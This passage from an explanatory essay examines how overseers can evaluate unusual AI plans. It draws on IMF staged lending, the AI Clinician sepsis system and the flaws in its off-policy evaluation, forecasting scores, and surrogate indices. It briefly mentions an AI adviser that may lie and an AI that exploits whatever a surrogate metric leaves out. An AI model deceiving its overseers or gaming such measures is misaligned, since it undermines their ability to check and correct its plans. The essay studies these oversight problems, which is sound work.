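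If a government cuts its deficit by 10 percent of GDP, output should fall by 5 percent with a multiplier of 0.5 and by 15 percent with a multiplier of 1.5. The gap is close to the one in Greece. Countries that planned larger cuts were also in deeper trouble, which might have reduced their growth anyway. Blanchard and Leigh checked for several such causes, including bank crises and high public debt, and the relationship held. It was weaker in later forecasts, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistake or because the multipliers had fallen.

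Blanchard and Leigh found this error by comparing 26 countries that had made cuts of different sizes. They could not have found it from Greece alone, because one country's recession has many possible causes. An overseer of many AI plans could similarly check whether forecasts fail most in the plans that rely most on a particular assumption.

### Why lenders pay for the next stage

A review protects the overseer only if somebody is willing to act on a bad result. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide a company's research money between its divisions. Some had chosen a division to fund in an earlier round, and others inherited somebody else's choice. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.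 Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

An overseer who continues after a bad stage may not be making this mistake. In the worked example, continuing was correct when the first stage revealed nothing. The students' behaviour was an error because the division's prospects did not depend on who had chosen it.

Lenders also have practical reasons to keep lending. Easterly suggests that the IMF and World Bank may have made new loans to help countries repay old ones. If so, refusing would have exposed the earlier loans as bad. He also cites a 2002 report by the IMF's evaluation office, which found that half of all outstanding IMF loans were to countries that had spent at least seven of the previous ten years under programmes. According to that report, aid donors had cut back their funds, and other lenders and the G7 governments pressed the IMF to stay involved because its presence served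 as a seal of approval. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief from Boston University, adds that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with easier conditions.

Waivers make it easy to continue without admitting that anything has gone wrong. A waiver is sometimes the right response, as it probably was for Ghana. But in a 2002 paper, the IMF acknowledged that its guidance on waivers had "become interpreted so loosely as to have lost much of its force." Three years later, IMF reviewers found that waivers for missed structural conditions were no rarer, and were more common in standard loans. Governments were more often carrying out the waived reforms later, which suggests that some of the original deadlines had been unrealistic. Fewer programmes were breaking down permanently, which could mean either that programmes were better or that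 reviews were more lenient. The waiver figures are not enough to tell which.

When a programme fails, its supporters can say that the government did not follow it or that an outside shock disrupted it. Either may be true. But if they explain every failure in one of these ways and credit every success to the programme, no result can count against it.

Easterly tested one excuse for the poor results, bad luck in world markets. If that were the cause, the heavy borrowers should have suffered unusually large falls in the price of their exports relative to their imports. On average, that price fell by 0.5 percent a year, the same as in all developing countries. It fell by 2.6 percent a year in Zambia, where income per person shrank, but by 2.3 percent in Uganda and 3.3 percent in Pakistan, which had two of the best growth records in the group. Blaming the borrowers for not following the programmes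 raises the question of why the lenders kept paying them.

Both sides could agree beforehand which events would excuse a shortfall, how large a shortfall each event would excuse, and what they would change in response. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that very few programmes contained explicit plans for a shock to growth.

### The IMF's reply

There is evidence that the IMF uses its reviews to adjust loan terms as well as to approve the next payment. The same evaluators found no consistent bias towards excessive austerity between 2008 and 2019. The IMF tended to ease the required deficit cuts when growth fell short and to demand more when governments fell behind on the cuts. The ability to adjust terms is an advantage of staging that the worked example leaves out, because its overseer can only continue or stop. However, if reviewers mistake the effects of a recession for a lack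 of effort, they will ask for more cuts and deepen the recession.

The evaluators recommended, among other things, that the IMF use more realistic multipliers and plan more for growth shortfalls. The IMF's managing director and board broadly endorsed the recommendations, as the director of the evaluators' office reports in the foreword to the full evaluation (Collyns 2021, in *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs*).

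In September 2026 the board finished another review, this time of programmes from 2018 to 2024. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, it concluded that the programmes had responded quickly to the pandemic and other shocks, and that countries which took timely and sustained measures had rebuilt their finances. It attributed the failures to repeated shocks and poor implementation. Those are the two standard excuses, and they may be correct, but the IMF would have to show that the successful countries had faced similar shocks or that the unsuccessful ones had done less.

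The planned changes should make such claims easier to check. Programmes will make more use of alternative scenarios, staff will regularly compare results with the original targets, and the IMF will assess programmes more systematically when they end. Using the original targets guards against mid-programme changes to forecasts, like those in Poland. The IMF will pilot some of the changes first.

The board was less united on how quickly governments should cut their deficits. Most directors favoured earlier cuts where necessary and feasible, but several warned against recommending them generally, especially for poor countries and those in conflict. Nabil Abdo of the charity Oxfam called early cuts "the same failed shock therapy" in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026), though he welcomed the board's attention to who bears the cost.

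Early cuts also reduce what a review can save. If the first stage of the example costs 15 and the second 5, the whole plan is still worth −6, but stopping after the first stage saves less, so q has to exceed one third instead of 0.3. The difference is small, and early cuts might make up for it by producing clearer results sooner, though in Greece they did not do so in the first year.

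## An AI system that recommended unusual sepsis treatment

The developers of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, had to judge its treatment plan from old hospital records, before any doctor had followed it. They could not watch the plan in use and change it along the way, as IMF staff can with a programme.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure may fall dangerously, so doctors give fluid through a vein and, if that is not enough, vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives a hospital death rate of over 40 percent for septic shock, in which fluid alone cannot restore blood pressure, and notes that doctors still disagree about the right pressure and the right balance of fluid and vasopressors. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs and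 harm other organs. If a doctor holds back fluid and the patient's blood pressure stays low for hours, that decision may be saving the patient or letting the organs fail.

### How the system chose doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. They had records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and trained the system on 80 percent of them. They divided up to three days of each patient's stay into four-hour periods and described each period by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. An algorithm then grouped periods with similar measurements into 750 states.

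In each state the system could choose among 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The developers estimated from the records how often patients in one state moved to each of the others after a given dose. The system could then work backwards, preferring doses that tended to lead to states from which patients survived. Since it earned nothing for a good blood pressure reading, it could choose a dose that led to a bad reading today if that dose gave the patient a better chance of survival.

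The system learned to give less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In a second database of 79,073 US admissions, doctors gave patients vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30 percent of the time.

Suppose the system recommends a large dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure looks acceptable. It learned from more patients than any doctor treats in a career, so it may have found a pattern that doctors missed. The dose may also be an artefact of the records. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely try out a treatment policy the way they can try out a game-playing program.

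Watching one patient also would not show overseers whether the system's advice was farsighted or the result of a malfunction. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, describes the effect of treatment on an individual with sepsis as largely unknowable.

### How sicker patients make a drug look harmful

Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Researchers call this confounding, because the severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the outcome. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients.

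| Patients | Deaths on a high dose | Deaths on a low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 300 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Less ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All | 125 of 400 (31%) | 100 of 600 (17%) |

The high dose saves lives in both groups, but patients who received it died almost twice as often overall because most of them were severely ill. A system that ignored severity would wrongly estimate that the high dose increases deaths.

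The AI Clinician compares patients in the same state, which removes much of this problem. As with IMF loans, unrecorded differences can still confound the comparison. For example, a doctor might raise a dose because of how the patient's skin looks.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a system on sepsis records from the same Boston database. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no severely ill patients who had gone untreated, so the system recommended an option that had no bad results only because doctors had rarely tried it.

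Confounding of this kind should make a system recommend drugs too little. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so its most unusual advice needs another explanation, either a real discovery or a different error.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Off-policy evaluation uses records of what people did under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would work. The AI Clinician's developers used a method based on importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the new policy would have given.

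The method gives each patient a weight. At every decision, it multiplies that weight by the probability that the new policy would give the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors' policy would. If doctors gave the recommended dose to a quarter of patients in some state, a patient who received it counts four times, also representing three others whose doctors chose differently. If the new policy would never have given the dose, the patient's weight becomes zero.

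This filter leaves few patients. If doctors agreed with the policy on half of all decisions, independently each time, about 1 patient in 8,000 would match it for 13 periods in a row, which is the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data. When they tested their policy on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for 3.7 periods on average, much less than the typical patient. In a group of 25 with a true death rate of 20 percent, there is about a one in ten chance that two or fewer will die. A policy with no benefit would then appear to have cut deaths by more than half.

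The figure of 25 does not apply directly to the AI Clinician, because its developers assumed that their policy would choose some other dose 1 percent of the time. When a doctor's dose differed from the policy's, the patient's record therefore counted for less in the evaluation but was not excluded. But Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, concluded more generally that old records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, were among the co-authors. The recommendations that differ most from what doctors do are the ones that most need checking, but an overseer has the least evidence about them.

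In the second database, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. With rewards of +100 and −100, a score of 84.5 implies that at most about 8 percent of patients would die, whereas 16.4 percent actually died in hospital. An improvement that large would be remarkable, since the developers wrote that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, oddly, the developers' own results showed a policy of giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the system. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the method scores a no-drug policy only on patients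 who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

The reply responds to the criticism that the AI Clinician scored well by leaving patients untreated. It also concedes that a dangerous policy can score well, so a high score is weak evidence for any policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a similar flaw and does not use this kind of scoring.

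The developers' other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted mortality against this gap for their own policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three graphs had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Very sick patients get very large doses, so almost any policy that recommends smaller doses than those will seem to work best where doctors agreed with it. Even so, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of comparison to support a later system that recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

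### Looking at individual recommendations

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and plotted its advice for one patient. The patient's blood pressure was below the usual target for much of a 15-hour stretch, and the rebuilt system recommended no treatment. They blamed the reward, which gave the system no incentive to learn that vasopressors raise blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. They also defended the reward, because trials had shown that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen survival. In the CAST trial, for example, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but reduced survival. These points are sound, but an overseer can leave blood pressure out of the reward and still use it to check whether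 the system has learned what the drugs it recommends do.

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues made that check using the developers' published code. They looked for states in which the system recommended much more aggressive treatment than was normal practice. In one, the patients' measurements were almost normal, and doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The system recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination in six of the 632 times the state occurred.

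Six cases are too few to justify such a dose. If a fifth of patients die whatever the treatment, all six will survive by luck about a quarter of the time. A system that compares many rare doses and picks the one with the best record will often pick one whose record is due to luck. The developers had tried to prevent this by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times. They told Jeter and colleagues that the AI Clinician did not suggest decisions that doctors had almost never made. But by their own count, in 237 of the 750 states the system recommended an action that doctors had taken at most 5 percent of the time.

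One patient in the near-normal state was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had begun removing fluid, and she later went home in good condition. The system would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

Ji and colleagues then used the system's own model to simulate what would happen to her. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before moving them. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed after the dose, whereas real vasopressors act within half an hour. A doctor can see that these intermediate predictions are wrong without waiting 90 days or giving anyone the drug.

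Overseers can also train the system again and see whether its advice stays the same. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement fell to 14 percent. If the system had found a real pattern that doctors had missed, its advice should not depend so heavily on an arbitrary choice by the programmer.

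The developers had run their own check by simulating patients under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, 22.47 percent died, compared with 22.5 percent in reality. This shows the model can reproduce the average result of treatments that doctors often gave, but it could still be wrong about a dose they gave six times in 632.

### Rules against known dangers

The developers had always described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was not ready for patients. In Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, some of them joined safety engineers to define four decisions that they considered clearly hazardous:

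- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure who also seems short of fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of these hazardous choices 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. The researchers then trained a new version with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. It would have made 18,929, which is 12 percent fewer than the doctors. The original system would have made the first kind of hazardous choice, the one that worried Jeter and colleagues, less often than doctors did.

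Doctors left low blood pressure largely untreated in 54 percent of the cases covered by the first rule. Festor and colleagues suggest the doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the decisions the rule classifies as unsafe were good, and a system trained to avoid them will overtreat those patients.

The penalty lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors, and the researchers concluded that making the policy safer had not reduced its performance much. But on the scale used in 2018, a value of 0 would mean that about half the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost none of the AI's patients would die. In the Boston records, about 19 percent of patients had died within 90 days, so these unrealistic estimates are a poor guide to how much the penalty reduced performance.

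Such rules can stop a system from repeating mistakes that experts already recognise, but they don't help with an unusual dose that breaks none of the four rules, like the one for the woman recovering from surgery.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

A doctor at the bedside would be the last check on an AI system's recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses.

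The doctors had to say whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92 percent of the unsafe ones. Doctors who did neither were not necessarily following the advice, since they could let the machine proceed and still prescribe something else.

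If 10 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with these error rates would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 26 of the 90 safe ones, so about three quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Pressure from colleagues can also change a doctor's decision. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued against the doctor's decision up to three times, and two junior doctors gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

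Explanations might help doctors tell the two kinds of advice apart. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 doctors in the same experiment whose eye movements could be recorded. The screen showed four explanations alongside each recommendation: how much better the system rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past patients who had most influenced the advice.

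Doctors fixed their eyes on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 19 doctors, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. They also couldn't measure whether the four explanations prevented mistakes, because every doctor saw all of them.

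An earlier experiment included that comparison, though without deliberately unsafe advice. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. Some cases came with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI recommendation, and some with the recommendation and an explanation listing the measurements that had influenced it most. The recommendation moved the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on its own and by 85 ml an hour with the explanation. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same either way. Doctors who rated the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them.

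These explanations probably failed because they would look much the same for good and bad advice. A system can weigh blood pressure heavily whether its recommendation is sound or confounded. Knowing that doctors had chosen this dose 6 times in 632 would be more useful. However, the explanation closest to that was the list of past patients, which the doctors in the simulated ward rated lowest of the four. Explanations may work better where doctors can check them against something they can see. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* concerns chest X-rays, where a doctor can look at the part of the image that the AI points to. A doctor judging a dose has no such image to check, and the problem is worse if the adviser may be lying.

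Both kinds of unsafe advice in the simulated ward were doses that most specialists would reject, so the experiment measured whether doctors notice advice that other doctors consider wrong. It did not include a dose that looked wrong but was better. Festor and colleagues call that situation the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI's advice is better on average but sometimes harmful, and comes without the context a doctor needs to tell whether it is harmful in a given case.

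### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

A newer system avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems by staying closer to what doctors do. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 6,928 patients in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Its recommendations matched the doctors' vasopressor decisions 90.5 percent of the time and their fluid decisions 67.6 percent of the time. It scored higher than the doctors overall on a version of the same importance-sampling method. But its advantage disappeared in complex cases, which doctors most want help with, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

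The researchers then gave 228 American intensive-care doctors up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without advice, the doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time. With a single AI recommendation, they did so 56.3 percent of the time, although chance could explain the improvement. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8 percent of the time.

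The doctors did better than the AI's advice partly by adjusting it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a dose one step away, and those doses were much more likely to be optimal than doses further away. A few doctors wrote that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But the advice also made doctors more likely to choose the recommended treatment, which they did 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent without advice. This effect was about as strong when the advice was bad.

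Two formats designed to leave doctors more freedom did not help. Doctors who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9 percent of the time, and doctors who saw options to avoid chose one 42.9 percent of the time.

Sivaraman and colleagues measured quality by expert opinion, so a treatment that was better than the experts realised would have counted as a mistake. Only patients' survival can show that such a treatment is better, and good results on old records do not guarantee improved survival. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

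In 2023 Nagendran and colleagues reported that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, on new patients, was under way. A randomised trial could compare death rates with and without the system, but detecting a fall from 20 to 18 percent would take about 6,000 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards. Doctors in the trial would surely be able to overrule the system, so the result would apply to the advice they accepted. They would usually reject the doses that looked most wrong, leaving those doses almost untested.

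## Forecasters scored on near events and trusted on distant ones

Ji and colleagues found faults in the AI Clinician's model by checking its short-term predictions. An overseer could make such checks a general rule. The AI system would make a series of intermediate predictions before a plan starts, and the overseer would let it carry out more of the plan as those predictions came true.

To apply the rule, the overseer needs a way to score predictions. The most common is the Brier score,

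(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose the health-service planner gives a 95 percent chance that the merged clinic will treat fewer than 900 patients a week after two months, and an 80 percent chance that nine in ten nurses will have transferred by week six. If both forecasts come true, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.04, an average of about 0.02, where lower is better. If the first comes true but the nurses resign, the second score is 0.64 and the average is 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 the planner would get by giving both events a 50 percent chance.

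Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating what they believe. If they think an event has a 70 percent chance, they can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 percent, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

### Predictions worth asking for

The planner's forecast about patient numbers scores better, but it gives the overseer no reason to trust the plan, because patient numbers would also fall in a malfunction. A useful prediction is likely to come true if the plan is farsighted and unlikely to if it is a malfunction. Suppose the nurses transfer in 90 percent of farsighted plans and 30 percent of malfunctions. If they transfer, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an overseer who began at even odds should be 75 percent confident in the plan. If they don't, the ratio is one seventh, and the overseer's confidence should fall to 12.5 percent.

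An average over many predictions hides this difference. A system could build an excellent record from fifty forecasts like the one about patient numbers, and the overseer would learn nothing from it. A bad record can be equally uninformative, as Poland's missed output forecasts were. The overseer should therefore choose the questions and estimate beforehand how often a faulty plan would pass.

### How well AI systems forecast

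On questions that resolve soon, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the institute generates others from databases, such as records of share prices. In October 2025, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower scores are better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters'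 median on the market questions.

ForecastBench also publishes an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. In July the superforecasters scored 69.3 overall and the fourth-ranked system scored 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, the company that built that system. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

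In a more recent comparison from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could easily produce the 0.26-point gap, but four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

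These results mostly concern near events. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and the preliminary ranking after about ten days, so it can earn a high place from events only weeks away. Seeing the current market price also helps it on the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that no AI system or group of people had clearly beaten that price by August, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. An overseer judging an unusual plan has no market price to start from.

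Judging a plan also requires a conditional forecast of what will happen if the overseer approves it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to think the systems have improved but remain behind superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the plan's effect. If the overseer is likely to approve the clinic merger only in a year when a government grant arrives, the planner can correctly forecast that approval will be followed by a rise to 1,200 patients a week, even though the grant would have caused that rise without the merger. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

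### From weeks to decades

Nobody knows whether an AI system that forecasts the next two months well will also forecast the next ten years well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it an open question whether AI systems' accuracy would extend to distant and loosely defined events. Today's systems are too new for anyone to have scored their ten-year forecasts.

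Accuracy may not carry over to a new subject either. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months.

People have made long-range forecasts for much longer, but their record is hard to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964, for example, predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and Muehlhauser usually had no simple baseline for comparison, such as an extension of the existing trend. Even when a forecast was precise, the sources needed to check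 it sometimes disagreed. An overseer can avoid most of these problems by settling the wording, probability, baseline and data source before the plan starts.

The best evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The table shows Brier scores for specialists in each topic and for the other forecasters. The baseline gives every country the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

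| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts on both topics became less accurate the further ahead they were, but errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders, where specialists had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' scores after five years were barely better than the others' and no better than the baseline. Their advantage became clear only later, partly because there had been just one change of nuclear status to score in the first five years.

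A forecast's topic could matter more than its distance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Specialists did so 97 percent of the time in 25-year nuclear forecasts and 86 percent of the time in 5-year border forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a chance, and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear changes. The results show that people can make good 25-year forecasts about some things, but give little reason to expect the same for a hospital system or an economy, where conditions can change much faster.

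An example from the same paper shows how accuracy on near events can mislead. Two imaginary forecasters in 1997 both give an 18 percent chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of getting the weapons. The other reverses the two figures. The regime survived, so the second forecaster would have scored 0.01 on survival and the first 0.64. But North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, so the scores would have been reversed on whether the regime would get weapons if it survived. An overseer who used the survival scores to decide whom to trust about weapons would have picked the wrong forecaster.

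Scores are also a poor guide to the risk of disasters that have not happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but that does not show that 13 percent was too high. If a plan carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, a forecaster who always puts the risk at zero has a 60 percent chance of a perfect record after ten years, and would then outscore someone who correctly said 5 percent.

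For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster much more heavily for dismissing something that then happens, though still only after it has happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

### Combining early measurements

An overseer can also measure several early results and use past data to predict the final outcome from them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this by combining two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and everyone's early results, but not the long-term outcome. The second records the same early measurements and the long-term outcome, but not who was treated. Researchers use the second dataset to build a formula that predicts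 the long-term outcome from the early measurements. They then apply it to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people with and without the treatment.

The method depends on three assumptions. Let W be the treatment, S the early measurements, Y the long-term outcome, X a person's background characteristics, and P the data set the person belongs to. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

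- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X in the experiment. Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with it (1) or without it (0). Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. Among people with the same background and the same early results, those who had the treatment do no better or worse in the long run than those who did not.
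- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early results lead to the same long-term outcomes in both data sets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had offered the programme to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040. Over nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to estimate it from Riverside's early results and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

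| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate of nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. An overseer who assumed after 18 months that the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80 percent, while the surrogate index was close to the actual benefit. For earnings, the index estimated a gain of $239 a quarter after 18 months, compared with an actual gain of $249.

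However, the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. With only the first quarter's data, the index found about a sixth of the true effect. The test was also easier than it looks, because the first six quarters made up a sixth of the period whose average the index had to predict. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked on past programmes, so that later researchers would know how many measurements they need.

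Surrogate estimates have been less accurate elsewhere. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared them with the actual results of nine long trials in developing countries and found that the estimates tended to be too low. An overseer who relied on them might reject some farsighted plans.

The index can also be badly wrong when a plan affects the outcome by a route that the measurements miss, as the drugs in CAST did. In the simplest case, the plan's true effect is

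γ × (effect on the early measurement) + δ

where γ is how much the outcome usually changes with the measurement, and δ is the plan's effect by every other route. The index estimates only the first part, because the surrogacy assumption sets δ to zero.

Suppose that in past records, each extra percentage point of patients seen within two weeks was associated with two fewer deaths a year. The clinic merger raises that share by ten points, so the index predicts 20 fewer deaths a year. But people in the outlying towns now live an hour from emergency care, and 30 more of them die each year. Overall, the merger leads to ten more deaths a year, although the index predicts 20 fewer.

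Measuring ambulance times as well could have revealed the problem. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measurements for this reason. In their example of online advertising, clicks may predict purchases well when advertisements are informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who buy nothing. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. An AI system that searches for plans with a high index will tend to exploit whatever the index leaves out, so its plans need to be checked with more measurements than a plan somebody chose for other reasons.

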